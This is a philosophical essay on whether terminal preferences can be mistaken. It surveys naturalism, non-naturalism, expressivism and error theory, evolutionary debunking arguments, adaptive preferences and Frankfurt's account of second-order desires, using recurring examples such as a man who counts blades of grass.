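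Velleman's aim may rule out even less. The man knows that he loves counting grass, so it makes sense to him that he spends his days doing it. He would fall short of the aim only if his behaviour puzzled him, perhaps because he thought he had no patience for trivial tasks. He could then meet the aim either by giving up counting or by changing his view of himself. Silverstein notes that Kieran Setiya and others have argued that constitutive aims are too thin to settle most practical questions, but treats this as a separate objection from Enoch's.

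Foot has more to say about particular ends. She told Voorhoeve that someone who thinks the most important thing in life is to be fashionable is likely to live superficially, and that we understand a dying person who says, "I have wasted so much of my life on things that didn't matter!" She could say something similar about the actress's wish for fame or the man's devotion to counting grass. But she admits that she has not explored very far what makes a life deep or superficial. A peacock with a dull tail will fail to attract a mate, but the man who counts grass may have all he needs to live contentedly to old age. To call his end defective, Foot has to judge that counting grass is a poor use of a human life, and he could know all about how human beings live without accepting that judgment.

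## Whether reasons are natural facts, irreducible facts or neither

Someone who says that counting grass is a poor use of a human life seems to be stating a fact. Naturalists, non-naturalists and anti-realists disagree about whether there is such a fact and, if so, what kind of fact it is.

### Moore's open question

In 1903, Moore argued that goodness could not be a natural property. Suppose a philosopher claims that "good" means "pleasant". Asking whether pleasant things are good would then be like asking whether pleasant things are pleasant, and nobody who understood the words could doubt the answer. But people can sensibly doubt whether everything pleasant is good. Moore thought the same would happen with any natural description a philosopher might offer. Brooks (2019), in *General Arguments against Ethical Naturalism*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

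1. For any natural description N, "Is N good?" is an open question, which means that someone who understands it can still doubt the answer.
2. If the question is open, "good" does not mean N.
3. If "good" does not mean N, then "good" and "N" do not refer to the same property.
4. So "good" does not refer to any natural property.

The same argument applies to the naturalist proposal that having a reason to do something consists in its fulfilling a present desire. The man who counts grass can know that counting fulfils his desire and still wonder whether he has a reason to count.

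Naturalists often reject step 3. "Water" and "H2O" do not mean the same thing, and people who understood the word "water" could have doubted that water was H2O, but chemists discovered that it is. Similarly, "good" and some natural description might express two concepts that pick out one property, and we might have to learn this by investigating the world rather than by thinking about words.

The philosopher Frank Jackson objects to step 2 instead, because a correct analysis need not be obvious. Someone who knows what a prime number is may still have to work out whether 1,009 is one. Brooks also thinks the argument's reach far beyond naturalism is a reason to suspect a flaw, since Moore also used it against theories that identify goodness with a supernatural property, such as having God's approval.

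These replies show that goodness could be a natural property even though the question stays open, but they do not establish which natural property it is.

### Jackson's argument from supervenience

Jackson also has a positive argument, which McNaughton and Rawling explain and criticise in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*. It starts from the widely accepted claim that the normative *supervenes* on the descriptive, which means that there can be no normative difference without a descriptive one. For example, if two men count grass in two worlds that are alike in every descriptive respect, including the men's thoughts, counting cannot be worthwhile for one of them and not for the other.

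Jackson asks us to write a complete description of each possible right act and the world in which it takes place: D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. By supervenience, any act that fits one of these descriptions is right. Any right act also fits one of them, because the list covers every possible right act. So "is right" and "fits D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or …" apply to exactly the same acts in every possible world. Jackson holds that if two properties necessarily belong to the same things, they are one property, so he concludes that rightness is a descriptive property.

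The list is infinitely long, and Jackson accepts that people may need the word "right" to see what its items have in common. McNaughton and Rawling compare the items to tin openers. Each tin opener is a physical object, but no one could use physics alone to explain why they belong together, because physics has no concept of a purpose.

Whether the argument works depends on what counts as one property. Every triangle has three angles and three sides, but having three angles and having three sides seem to be different properties. Lewis thought we sometimes want to count them as two and sometimes do not. McNaughton and Rawling think we should count such properties separately when discussing reasons. Suppose that if Anne read to Betty, both would enjoy it and nobody would be worse off. Anne then has a reason to read to Betty *because* it would please them both. McNaughton and Rawling argue that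 if one property holds because of another, the two are not the same.

This is less decisive than it looks. We also say that a pan is hot because its molecules are moving fast, yet many people think its heat just is this motion. So perhaps "because" can link two descriptions of one fact.

McNaughton and Rawling argue that non-naturalists do not need to believe in strange objects or events. It is an ordinary fact that a woman would enjoy walking in the hills. It is a further fact that her enjoyment would give her a reason to go, and they think only this further fact is irreducible. Parfit can agree that what agony is like is a natural fact. He need only insist that the further fact, that this gives us a reason to avoid agony, is not natural.

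### Parfit's objections to naturalism

Parfit (2011), in *On what matters*, calls naturalism "close to Nihilism" because he thinks that normativity is an illusion unless some facts are irreducibly normative. His Normativity Objection is that natural and normative facts are too different to be the same. We know without research that a river could not turn out to be a sonnet. Parfit thinks we can know in the same way that the fact that someone ought to jump from a burning building could not turn out to be a fact about causes or desires. In *Normativity*, he accuses naturalists of confusing important natural facts with the normative truth that those facts are important.

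*The World is Not Enough* (2019) describes this view as holding that understanding normative concepts is enough to see that naturalism is false. The obvious reply is that people might once have felt just as sure that water could not be a swarm of tiny particles. Parfit answers that the old concepts of water and heat had a gap that science could fill. "Heat" meant something like "whatever it is that melts ice and burns skin", and physicists found out what it was. He thinks the concept of a reason has no such gap. So the two sides disagree about whether "reason" has a gap, like "heat", or has none, like "sonnet", and it is hard to see how to settle this without already having a view about naturalism.

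Suppose a naturalist claims, as an important discovery about what people have reason to do, that having a reason to do something is the same as its being likely to fulfil a desire. Parfit's Triviality Objection is that if these are a single property, we learn from the claim only that this property is the same as itself, not that acts with one property also have a different one.

"Water is H2O" is also about one substance, yet it was a discovery. Parfit replies that it was informative because it connected being H2O with other properties of water, such as filling lakes and quenching thirst. A naturalist can similarly say that their claim about reasons connects fulfilling desires with the role reasons play in people's lives, such as guiding advice and settling decisions. Parfit would object that this is only more psychology and leaves out the normative fact. That objection relies on the Normativity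 Objection again, so the Triviality Objection adds little to the case against naturalism.

The philosopher David Copp gives the most extensive recent reply in *Ethical naturalism and the problem of normativity* (2024). Copp had already answered five of Parfit's arguments in *Normativity and reasons* (2012). In the 2024 book, he also responds to Moore and to the charge that natural and normative facts are "just too different". He argues that naturalists can explain what normativity is better than their rivals can. In *Morality in a natural world* (2019), he complains that non-naturalists "appear simply to postulate normativity".

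Parfit accepts that he cannot explain normativity in other terms. He says the same of time and logic, and does not think this is a reason to doubt that there are truths about them. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it does not answer Copp's comparison. If a naturalist can explain what reasons are in a way that fits what people say about them, that counts in favour of naturalism.

Copp (2003), in *Why naturalism?*, suggests a clearer way to distinguish naturalism from non-naturalism, on which moral properties are natural if they are empirical. The main issue is then whether experience could count for or against every substantive truth about what has these properties. The claim that agony is bad is a good test. It is hard to think of an observation that would show it to be false, but a naturalist could say that this is because everyone already has overwhelming evidence of what agony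 is like.

### The agony argument

Parfit has a separate argument against *subjectivism*, the view that all reasons come from desires. Some subjectivists are naturalists, but others are not. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, sets out the argument, which we can put like this:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. If all reasons came from desires, a person with no present desire to avoid future agony might have no such reason, even after informed deliberation.
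3. So not all reasons come from desires.

Parfit thinks that people simply like some sensations and dislike others, and that they make no mistake in doing so. On his view, the sensation of pain gives no one a reason to dislike it. He thinks the badness lies in the state of having a sensation one dislikes, and that everyone has a reason to want not to be in that state.

This lets subjectivists say that disliking a sensation is itself a kind of desire. Parfit argues that it is not, because a dislike cannot be satisfied. A patient's desire not to be in pain can be satisfied if the sensation stops or if he stops disliking it. He can also want to avoid next week's pain, but he can dislike only what he feels now.

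Sobel replies that these differences show only that disliking a sensation is not the same as wanting not to be in pain. The dislike may still be another kind of desire. For example, a permanent preference for one whisky over another is still a preference, even though drinking a glass does not satisfy it for good. Sobel adds that a person's likes and dislikes are about sensations she is having at the time, so they are as well informed as any attitude could be and are the kind of desire that subjectivists should give the most weight.

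The harder problem is timing. Suppose a woman will have a painful operation next month and does not care today how much it will hurt. She will hate the pain when it comes, but if only present desires give her reasons, she has no reason today to arrange an anaesthetic. Sobel thinks Parfit defines subjectivism too narrowly here, and that subjectivists can allow future desires to give people reasons now.

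This is a reasonable way to keep subjectivism, but it changes what subjectivists can say about terminal preferences. They can now criticize the woman's lack of concern by a standard outside her present desires. Even if she has no false beliefs and her present preferences are coherent, the fact that she will hate the pain counts against those preferences.

### The man who does not mind future Tuesdays

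Parfit's best-known example of an irrational preference concerns a man who cares about his whole future except for what will happen to him on Tuesdays. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit says this man would choose great agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on the Monday before or the Wednesday after. The man knows how much the agony will hurt and that he will be the one in pain. Parfit says that the greater pain is a reason not to choose the agony, and that its falling on a Tuesday is no reason to choose it.

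Nobody has this attitude, but Parfit thinks it resembles a common one. Many people put off an ordeal even though they know waiting will make it worse. Being further away does not make the pain any milder or any less theirs. According to Parfit, this preference is also irrational, though less obviously arbitrary than indifference to Tuesdays.

Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". Street is an anti-realist who thinks a person's values can be mistaken only by the standards of his other values. She uses the term "ideally coherent eccentrics" for imaginary people whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly, and she thinks they make no mistake.

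Street argues that the Tuesday man looks irrational because we have not pictured him fully. Richard Yetter Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Street considers two ways of filling in the story. In one, the man stops being indifferent when Tuesday arrives. On Sunday he books an agonising operation for Tuesday to spare himself a lesser pain on Wednesday, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to cancel it. His earlier and later selves are then in conflict. If his choice seems wrong, this may be because it resembles forcing pain on another person.

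In the other version, the man remains indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street calls him Indy and supposes that some odd evolutionary history has made him detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might be when walking on hot coals. He feels the pain but does not suffer from it in the ordinary way, so it makes sense that he would rather have it on a Tuesday.

Chappell replies that Indy is not the man Parfit had in mind. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it was Tuesday. His preference depends on how pain affects him, and the day matters only because his reactions change on that day. To test whether he is really indifferent to Tuesdays, Chappell offers him two options:

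- intense suffering on Tuesday, in a machine that makes him think it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself from it
- moderate suffering on Wednesday

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original character.

This is a good reply to the suggestion that a fuller picture would make the man seem reasonable. But Street could accept it and still say that a man who chose the machine would be very strange without being mistaken. Her theory does not require that we can sympathise with him.

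The example does not show that there are irreducible reasons either. A subjectivist who follows Sobel's advice can also criticise the man, as long as he will hate the agony on Tuesday. Only theories based solely on his present values imply that he is making no mistake.

### Deliberation

Enoch offers a different kind of argument for irreducible reasons in his 2011 book *Taking Morality Seriously*. Physicists are justified in believing in electrons because their best explanations require them. Enoch thinks people are similarly justified in believing in normative truths because deliberation requires them.

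Suppose a woman is deciding whether to become a lawyer or a philosopher. She is trying to find out which choice would be better, rather than tossing a coin or waiting to see which desire is stronger, and she assumes that there is an answer. Enoch argues that people cannot rationally give up deliberating, any more than they can rationally give up trying to explain the world. He concludes that they are justified in believing in the normative truths that deliberation presupposes.

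A subjectivist could say that the woman is only trying to find out what she cares about most, a fact about herself that she might get wrong. Enoch answers that she can also ask whether she ought to be guided by what she cares about. This describes some decisions well, but other people may stop deliberating once they know what they care about, and it is not clear that they have missed anything.

Needing something is also no evidence that it is there. A traveller lost in the desert needs water whether or not there is any nearby. Enoch can reply that our explanations aren't guaranteed to succeed either, since the world might have been inexplicable. But physicists can test theories about electrons, and some fail, whereas the woman could deliberate in the same way whether or not there were normative truths.

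Enoch also needs more than the claim that people are unable to stop deliberating because, as he said of the person falling from a height, being unable to avoid something gives it no authority. He therefore has to say that people *ought* not to give up deliberation, but anyone who doubts that there are normative truths will doubt this one too.

### Problems for non-naturalism

Non-naturalists disagree about the sense in which irreducible facts exist. In *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Guise of the Good*, Francesco Orsi classes Enoch as a robust non-naturalist, who thinks that these facts are part of what exists. Parfit thinks they exist only in a "non-ontological" sense, neither in space and time nor in some Platonic realm. Orsi is not sure exactly what this means. Both views face questions about supervenience, knowledge and motivation.

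Simon Blackburn raised the problem about supervenience. If the fact that agony gives people reasons is distinct from every natural fact about agony, why couldn't there be a world in which agony was just the same but gave nobody any reasons? Naturalists can answer easily, because they think there is no separate fact that could vary. McNaughton and Rawling answer by appealing to fundamental principles about what counts as a reason for what. If these principles hold in every possible world, worlds with the same natural facts must also have the same reasons.

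Parfit thinks that nothing further explains why the principles hold in every world. Many diseases are bad because they cause suffering, but he says that we cannot explain what makes suffering bad. Every theory leaves something unexplained, so this does not refute non-naturalism. But it gives naturalists an advantage, because they have one fewer necessary connection to accept without explanation.

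The problem about knowledge is that irreducible normative facts do not seem to cause anything, so people cannot detect them as they detect rain. Parfit compares them with truths about what is possible or necessary. We know that 5 + 3 equals 8 in every possible world, though nobody has observed this. The comparison shows that knowledge does not always require a causal link. It helps less with disagreement, because mathematicians can usually settle their disputes by proof, whereas philosophers who agree on all the natural facts may still disagree about whether counting grass is worthwhile. Street adds that evolution has shaped people's normative judgments, so it would be a coincidence if those judgments matched independent facts.

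A third problem is why anyone should care about these facts. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that knowing facts about what we ought to do does not settle what to do. Suppose the actress learns that, as a matter of irreducible fact, fame is not worth wanting. She might accept this and still ask whether to go on pursuing it. This is like Moore's open question, except that it challenges non-naturalists as well as naturalists.

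Parfit distinguishes the question "What shall I do?" from "What should I do?" The actress answers the first by making a decision, which no fact can settle and no adviser can make for her. The second question may have a true answer. In the interview, Parfit also denies that beliefs about reasons must motivate people. A deeply depressed woman may believe that she has a reason to act because she will later regret doing nothing, yet feel no inclination to act. Parfit suggests that most people have a standing desire to do what they have reason to do.

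This explains how beliefs about reasons can lead to action without any mysterious force, but it also makes their influence depend on a desire that someone might lack. Parfit can say that a person without that desire would still have a reason to care about reasons, but that reason would not move her. If Clarke-Doane's challenge is to find a fact that makes people act, non-naturalists cannot meet it. They can fairly reply that the truth about whether a preference is mistaken does not have to persuade anyone.

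### Expressing concern

*Expressivists* think that normative claims express attitudes or plans rather than describe facts. Parfit retells a story from R. M. Hare, an earlier philosopher who held a view of this kind. A young Swiss guest at Hare's house read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing mattered. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is to express concern about it. Since the guest was concerned about several things, he could not sincerely say that nothing mattered.

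Hare also asked what difference objective values would make. He imagined two worlds in which people care about the same things, one with objective values and one in which someone has destroyed them. He could see no difference between these worlds. Parfit replies that one of them must be impossible. If agony is bad, it is bad in every possible world, and if nothing could be bad, no world has objective values. Nobody can imagine both worlds and compare them, but this does not show that the two sides have nothing to disagree about. Parfit is right about this, though his reply does not show which world is possible.

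Blackburn and Gibbard developed more sophisticated versions of expressivism. Gibbard came to think that deciding what someone ought to do means making a plan for that person's situation. To say that the Tuesday man should choose the mild pain is roughly to plan to choose it if one were in his position, with his preferences. Blackburn wants expressivists to be able to say nearly everything that realists say. For example, an expressivist can insist that agony would be bad even if nobody minded other people's agony. In saying this, she expresses an attitude towards agony that covers imaginary cases too.

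Expressivism seems to explain supervenience. If the two cases were exactly alike, someone who condemned the first man's counting and praised the second's would have inconsistent attitudes. But Brooks notes that James Dreier thinks views like Blackburn's also have a problem with supervenience.

A further difficulty for expressivists is that people use normative words without expressing the matching attitude. A woman might say, "If counting grass is a waste of a life, he should stop," while having no view about whether it is a waste. If she then decides that it is, she can validly conclude that he should stop. Logicians normally call such an argument valid because its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Gibbard explains its validity by which combinations of beliefs and plans a person could consistently hold. The woman's first claim rules out condemning the life while planning to continue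 it, so once she condemns it, the only consistent option is to plan to stop. This is plausible for simple arguments, but expressivists need to show that it can handle everything people say with normative words.

### If all such claims are false

*Error theorists* agree with non-naturalists about what normative claims mean, but deny that there are any facts of that kind. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that objective values would be too "queer" to be part of the universe, because recognising them would somehow have to make people act. If error theorists are right, people who claim that something is worth wanting for its own sake are trying to state a fact, but no such claim is true.

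In the interview, Parfit first replies that beliefs about reasons do not have this strange power, as the case of the depressed woman shows. He then replies that the same argument would also get rid of reasons for belief. If there cannot be facts about what we have reason to care about, there cannot be facts about what we have reason to believe, and we might as well give up science and philosophy.

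Christopher Cowie, in *The Similarity Hypothesis in Metaethics*, discusses a way to resist this. Beliefs have a built-in aim, since a belief is correct only if it is true. If reasons for belief come from this aim, an error theorist can keep them while rejecting reasons for terminal preferences, because desires have no comparable aim. This argument develops the older idea that beliefs should match the world and desires need not.

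Cowie is not convinced. Explaining the aim of belief as the believer's intention to accept only what is true leaves out most beliefs, which people form by looking and listening without any such intention. It also leaves out the beliefs of wishful thinkers. Treating the aim as a norm that beliefs *ought* to meet avoids these problems, but it assumes a normative fact, which is what error theorists find puzzling.

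An error theorist can also accept Parfit's conclusion. Evidence may make a theory likely to be true even if there is no irreducible fact that people ought to believe it. Nobody would then have a reason, in Parfit's sense, to believe the error theory. That would be odd to say, but the theory could still be true.

### What these views imply about counting grass

Suppose a man knows all the natural facts and his only terminal preference is to count blades of grass. Naturalists would disagree about him. Those who tie reasons to desires will find no fault with his end, while those who tie reasons to human needs, as Foot does, may think he is making a serious mistake. Copp's book considers both desire-based and Aristotelian forms of naturalism, so someone persuaded of naturalism still has to choose between them.

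Non-naturalists who think that nothing about counting makes it worth doing for its own sake can still accept that the man who counts blades of grass has another kind of reason to do it. Parfit points out that fulfilling a desire often brings pleasure and failing to fulfil it can be distressing. These facts can give a person reasons, although the desire itself does not. If the man loves his afternoons on the lawn, he has a reason to spend them there, as he would with any other harmless pleasure, but he would be mistaken to value the counting itself.

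Street would say he is making no mistake. He wants nothing except to count, so he has no other value for counting to conflict with. If he also loved his daughter and missed her wedding to finish a corner of the lawn, Street could criticise him by the standard of his own love for her.

An expressivist can sincerely call him mistaken, expressing her own attitude to such a life or her plan not to live it even if she had his desires. Another expressivist might admire him, and no independent fact would show which of them was right. They would still disagree, in the way two people disagree when they have incompatible plans for the same afternoon.

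An error theorist thinks it is false that the man who counts grass ought to want something else, and also false that his life is worth living as it is. On this view, the man has no reason to count grass, but this is no criticism of him, because his neighbour has no reason to raise her children or cure diseases either.

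## Whether the causes of a preference count against it

Philosophers disagree about whether the origins of a terminal preference could ever give someone a reason to distrust it. Having a cause is not in itself a fault, but some causes do make a belief suspect. If a man learns that he thinks his neighbour is a thief only because a hypnotist suggested it, he should stop relying on that belief. The question is whether a preference's origins could matter in a similar way. For example, a father who wants his children to flourish for their own sake might learn that parents have this desire because ancestors who cared for their young left more descendants. Or a woman who once longed to study astronomy but no longer cares about it might realise that she lost interest just after learning that no university in her country would admit women.

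### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The best-known argument from evolution comes from Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She directs it against *realists* about value, who believe that some things are good, or are reasons, whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. They include non-naturalists such as Parfit and some naturalists. The argument runs roughly as follows:

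1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths about value, or that it led people towards those truths.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, people's values could be mostly correct only by extraordinary luck.
4. If it led people towards them, this must be because recognising such truths helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. But we can explain human values better without mentioning such truths.
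5. So realists cannot reconcile their view with the evolution of human values, unless they accept that most of what people value is probably mistaken.

Street supports premise 1 by listing judgements that people make in nearly every culture, such as that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should return a kindness. Creatures that lived by the reverse judgements would soon have died out. Street thinks that people inherit simpler tendencies rather than whole judgements, like a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and that these tendencies influence what people conclude when they reflect. If humans had evolved to live more like lions, men might feel that circumstances sometimes called for killing other men's children. Street admits that the biology is speculative, and she makes her argument conditional on its being roughly right.

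To support premise 3, she imagines someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. He might land there, but only by chance. Suppose there are six basic questions about value, each with two answers that are equally likely to be correct. If selection settled the answers independently of the truth, it would have a (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, chance of getting all six right. The chance would be even lower in practice, because there are far more than six questions and many have more than two possible answers.

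A realist might reply that people can correct for the influence of natural selection, since they have been criticising and revising their values for thousands of years. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But people can test a value only against their other values, together with the ordinary facts. If selection distorted all their values, they have been checking distorted values against one another.

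Premise 4 compares two explanations of how people evolved their values. The first is that our ancestors benefited from detecting irreducible truths about reasons. Detecting some truths does help an animal, since a deer that notices a wolf can run away. But most animals would gain nothing by detecting very low-frequency radio waves, and it is unclear what our ancestors would have gained by detecting truths about reasons, which cannot physically harm anyone. On Street's alternative, valuing one's children became common because it led parents to feed and protect them, whether or not this value was correct. Her explanation is simpler and also covers values that many people now reject, such as favouring one's own group over outsiders. Realists who reject this bias can hardly say that people evolved it because it is correct.

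### The third-factor reply

Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, points out that premise 4 overlooks the possibility that selection could have pushed people towards true judgements for some reason other than their truth. Suppose a colleague tells you that she will stay at home tomorrow, you believe her, and she does stay. Neither your belief nor her staying caused the other, but it is no coincidence that they match, because her intention explains both.

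*The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (Enoch, 2010) proposes a similar explanation for values. Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection tended to give people values that helped them survive, so those values tended to favour something good. Enoch can allow that other things matter more than survival and that selection sometimes led people astray. His explanation only requires that people begin with some true beliefs about value, which they can then use to correct their mistaken ones.

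Street objects that this reply assumes the kind of belief she has called into question, since creatures like us would probably believe that survival is good whether or not it was. As Berker explains, she compares two ways of defending our eyesight. The first is to argue that there is a table in front of us, that evolution gave us the eyes that show it to us, and that our eyes are therefore reliable. This argument is worthless. A better one is that animals that saw accurately tended to leave more offspring, because they were less likely to run into objects or be eaten by predators. This also relies on facts that people learned by looking, but it explains why accurate sight would be useful. Street thinks third-factor replies resemble the worthless argument.

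In a passage that Katzke quotes in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, Parfit answers that nobody could show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the time, and that this does not show that the clock is wrong. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, turns the point into a dilemma for Street. To suspect that evolution has given us mistaken beliefs about value, we have to think that what is good can differ from what helps us reproduce, which is itself a belief about value. If we may rely on such beliefs, we can use them to correct the mistakes evolution has caused. If we may not, we have no reason to think it has caused any. Katzke replies that Street doesn't have to assert that the two can differ, because nearly all realists already believe this, so she can argue that their own view undermines itself.

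Parfit's comparison is less reassuring if a second clock shows a different time. Suppose some intelligent insects evolved to care only about their colony, and thought that an individual's survival had no value of its own. They could argue that the colony's success is good, that selection led them to value it, and that selection therefore led them towards the truth. Their argument would have the same form as Enoch's, but they would be wrong about individual survival if it is good in itself. The third-factor reply shows that realists can consistently keep trusting their values after learning about evolution, but it gives little help to someone wondering which values to trust.

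### When there is no truth to track

Street's argument concerns whether beliefs about value are reliable, so it applies only if there are facts about value that don't depend on what people value. Kahane (2011) notes in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that people who use such arguments often overlook this. On Street's own view, natural selection and other causes gave people their first values, and what is valuable depends on the values people have. If so, evolution could not have led the father to value the wrong things from the start, although his values might still conflict with one another.

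Berker objects that this explains only why people are reliable about their own reasons. If a neighbour's reasons depend on the neighbour's values, the father could easily be wrong about those reasons, and evolution could have misled him. This is a serious problem for Street's general theory of value, but it matters less to someone examining his own ends.

A Humean would add that the father's desire for his children to flourish is not a belief, so it cannot be unreliable. The father may also believe that his children matter independently of what anyone wants, and Street's argument might lead him to give up that belief. But giving it up would be a reason to care less about them only if his concern depended on it, which seems unlikely. If Gregory is right that desires are beliefs about reasons, and those reasons are independent of what the father values, the argument threatens the desire more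 directly.

Someone who thinks there are no independent facts about value can therefore criticise a preference for its origins only by appealing to a further norm about how preferences should arise.

### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes that he cannot reach, declares them too sour and gives up on them. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), calls preferences like the fox's *adaptive*. The fox has this preference because he thinks the grapes are out of reach, not because of what they are like. Elster raises this as a problem for utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so only because he expects to go without them.

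The fox has a false belief about the grapes, which Hume could criticise. But the woman who wanted to study astronomy may know exactly what it is like and have stopped caring about it, so any criticism has to rest on how she lost interest.

It may also be sensible to stop wanting what one cannot have. La Fontaine ends his fable by asking whether the fox's response was better than complaining, and a woman who kept longing for a career closed to her might only make herself miserable. Breakey writes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators are willing to dismiss adaptive preferences altogether.

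Elster accepts that adjusting one's wants can be good when a person recognises her limits and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. He calls this *character planning*. The preface to the 2016 edition of his *Sour Grapes* contrasts it with the fox, whose desires change through a blind mechanism that works "behind his back". Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences, which are shaped by drives, from planned ones, which are shaped by preferences about what to want.

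In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that Elster never finds a satisfactory way to make this distinction. Both processes have causes, so calling the fox's change of mind "causal" does not set it apart. Calling it unconscious does not either, since people seldom decide to become hungry or sleepy. Preferences about what to want can also be adaptive. Marilyn Friedman describes a wife who was raised to want only obedient desires and so suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. Her preference for obedience may itself be a response to a society that offers little to independent women.

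Colburn proposes a different criterion, *covert* influence. An influence is covert if it could explain a preference only while the person was unaware of it. Suppose a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, and a man in the audience starts to want some. If he learns why, he may disown the desire or find another reason for it, such as liking the taste. Either way, the advertisements alone no longer explain a preference he sincerely accepts. Similarly, the fox could not think the grapes were sour while knowing that he thought so only because they were out of reach. Colburn objects to covert influence because it prevents people from deciding for themselves what is valuable, and he considers deciding this for oneself part of autonomy.

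The father's love is acceptable by this criterion because he can know that selection explains it and still love his children. The woman's indifference to astronomy may fail the test if it depends on her not realising that she lost interest because she was shut out. But if she learns this, thinks about it and still prefers gardening, her preference passes, although its history has not changed. So learning that a preference has a bad origin gives her a reason to re-examine it, but does not show that she should give it up.

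Luc Bovens argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that the fault in sour grapes lies in the resulting preferences, which are incoherent, whereas character planning leaves a person with coherent ones. The fox has changed his ranking of these grapes without changing his general reasons for liking grapes, while a planner can revise her reasons too. If Bovens is right, the fox's preference is defective because it fits badly with his others, and its history only helps to explain why it fits badly.

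### Whether debunking can be selective

Every preference has causes, so anyone who condemns some preferences for their origins has to explain why the same objection does not apply to the rest. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines views that give special weight to oneself or one's family, but not the principle that everyone's good matters equally. In *Evolution and impartiality*, Kahane (2014) replies that if their argument works, it also undermines the conviction that suffering is bad, since animals that did not mind injury would not have survived long. Kahane thinks that if de Lazari-Radek and Singer can defend this conviction, their argument against favouring one's family fails.

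Street would say that the badness of suffering was never an independent truth. She imagines a patient who takes medication that stops him minding a sensation he used to find painful, and then a drug that makes him enjoy it. It is hard to believe that he still has a reason to get rid of the sensation. This suggests that a person's aversion to a sensation is at least part of what makes it bad for him. Parfit could agree, but he would insist that people have reason to avoid sensations they dislike, and that this is an independent truth.

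Similar problems arise when people examine their own values. The father's love for his children and his bias against outsiders may both exist because they helped his ancestors to reproduce. If he wants to keep the love and lose the bias, he cannot justify treating them differently by pointing out that the bias evolved. He has to appeal to something else he values, such as fairness. But his concern for fairness has causes too, perhaps including the advantages of returning favours.

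If the father is a realist, he faces Street's objection that he is checking one distorted value against another. If he is an anti-realist, he can answer that he cares more deeply about fairness than about his group, and that this is all the authority his criticism of the bias needs. But then a man with the opposite priorities would have equally good grounds for keeping the bias and caring less about fairness. Street accepts such consequences. In an exchange with Parfit that Katzke discusses, she grants that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torture above all else would have reason to torture people, though she thinks most real people have no such reasons.

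We can ask the same question about norms for judging origins. Colburn's criterion relies on the value of autonomy, which people often learn from their upbringing. That value may pass the criterion's test, since a woman can know that her parents taught her to value autonomy and go on valuing it. But obedience might pass as well. The wife in Friedman's example could learn how her parents trained her to be obedient and still approve, because she thinks children should become what their parents want. Her parents' influence would no longer be covert, and she could not decide between autonomy and obedience just by asking where her attachment to each came from.

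## How reflection can endorse, refine or replace an end

The wife in Friedman's example cannot decide whether to go on being obedient just by knowing how her parents trained her. She can still ask whether she stands by the preference, how it fits with the other things she cares about, what it requires, and whether she should come to want something different. Roughly, each question can lead to a larger change than the one before. But it is often unclear what has changed, because a person who seems to revise something she wanted for its own sake may only be working out what a deeper preference requires.

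### Standing behind a desire

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt argues that people differ from other animals in caring about which desires move them. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving so that he can understand them, without wanting to take the drug. A person has a *second-order volition* when they want a particular desire to move them to act.

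Frankfurt imagines three addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and he wants that desire to win. When he gives in, he can truthfully say he took the drug against his will. The wanton addict may feel just as torn but does not care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

Suppose the unwilling addict craves the drug for its own sake. His second-order volition doesn't remove the craving or show that it rests on a mistake, but he no longer treats the craving as a guide to what he should do. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) develops this idea. He thinks a desire by itself gives a person a problem rather than a reason, because the person has to decide whether to accept it. If Frankfurt felt a desire to kill a son he loves, a simple Humean would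 say that he had some reason to do it, though much stronger reasons not to. Frankfurt says he would have no reason at all, because he would reject the desire outright.

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson asks why a second-order volition should have any authority over a craving, since it is just one more desire in the conflict. A person could be a wanton about his second-order desires too, and moving up to a third order raises the same question again. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress, saying that when someone commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no question about them remains. Watson replies that this is arbitrary if it just means refusing to go any higher. If the commitment is what matters, the higher orders are unnecessary, since people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

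Watson prefers to distinguish what a person desires from what she values. Her values are the ends and principles that she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. Desires can arise independently of these values, from upbringing as well as from hunger or anger. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may dread it even though she sees no reason to stay married. By this criterion, the wife's wish to have only obedient desires might be just a habit from her upbringing, even though it is a second-order desire.

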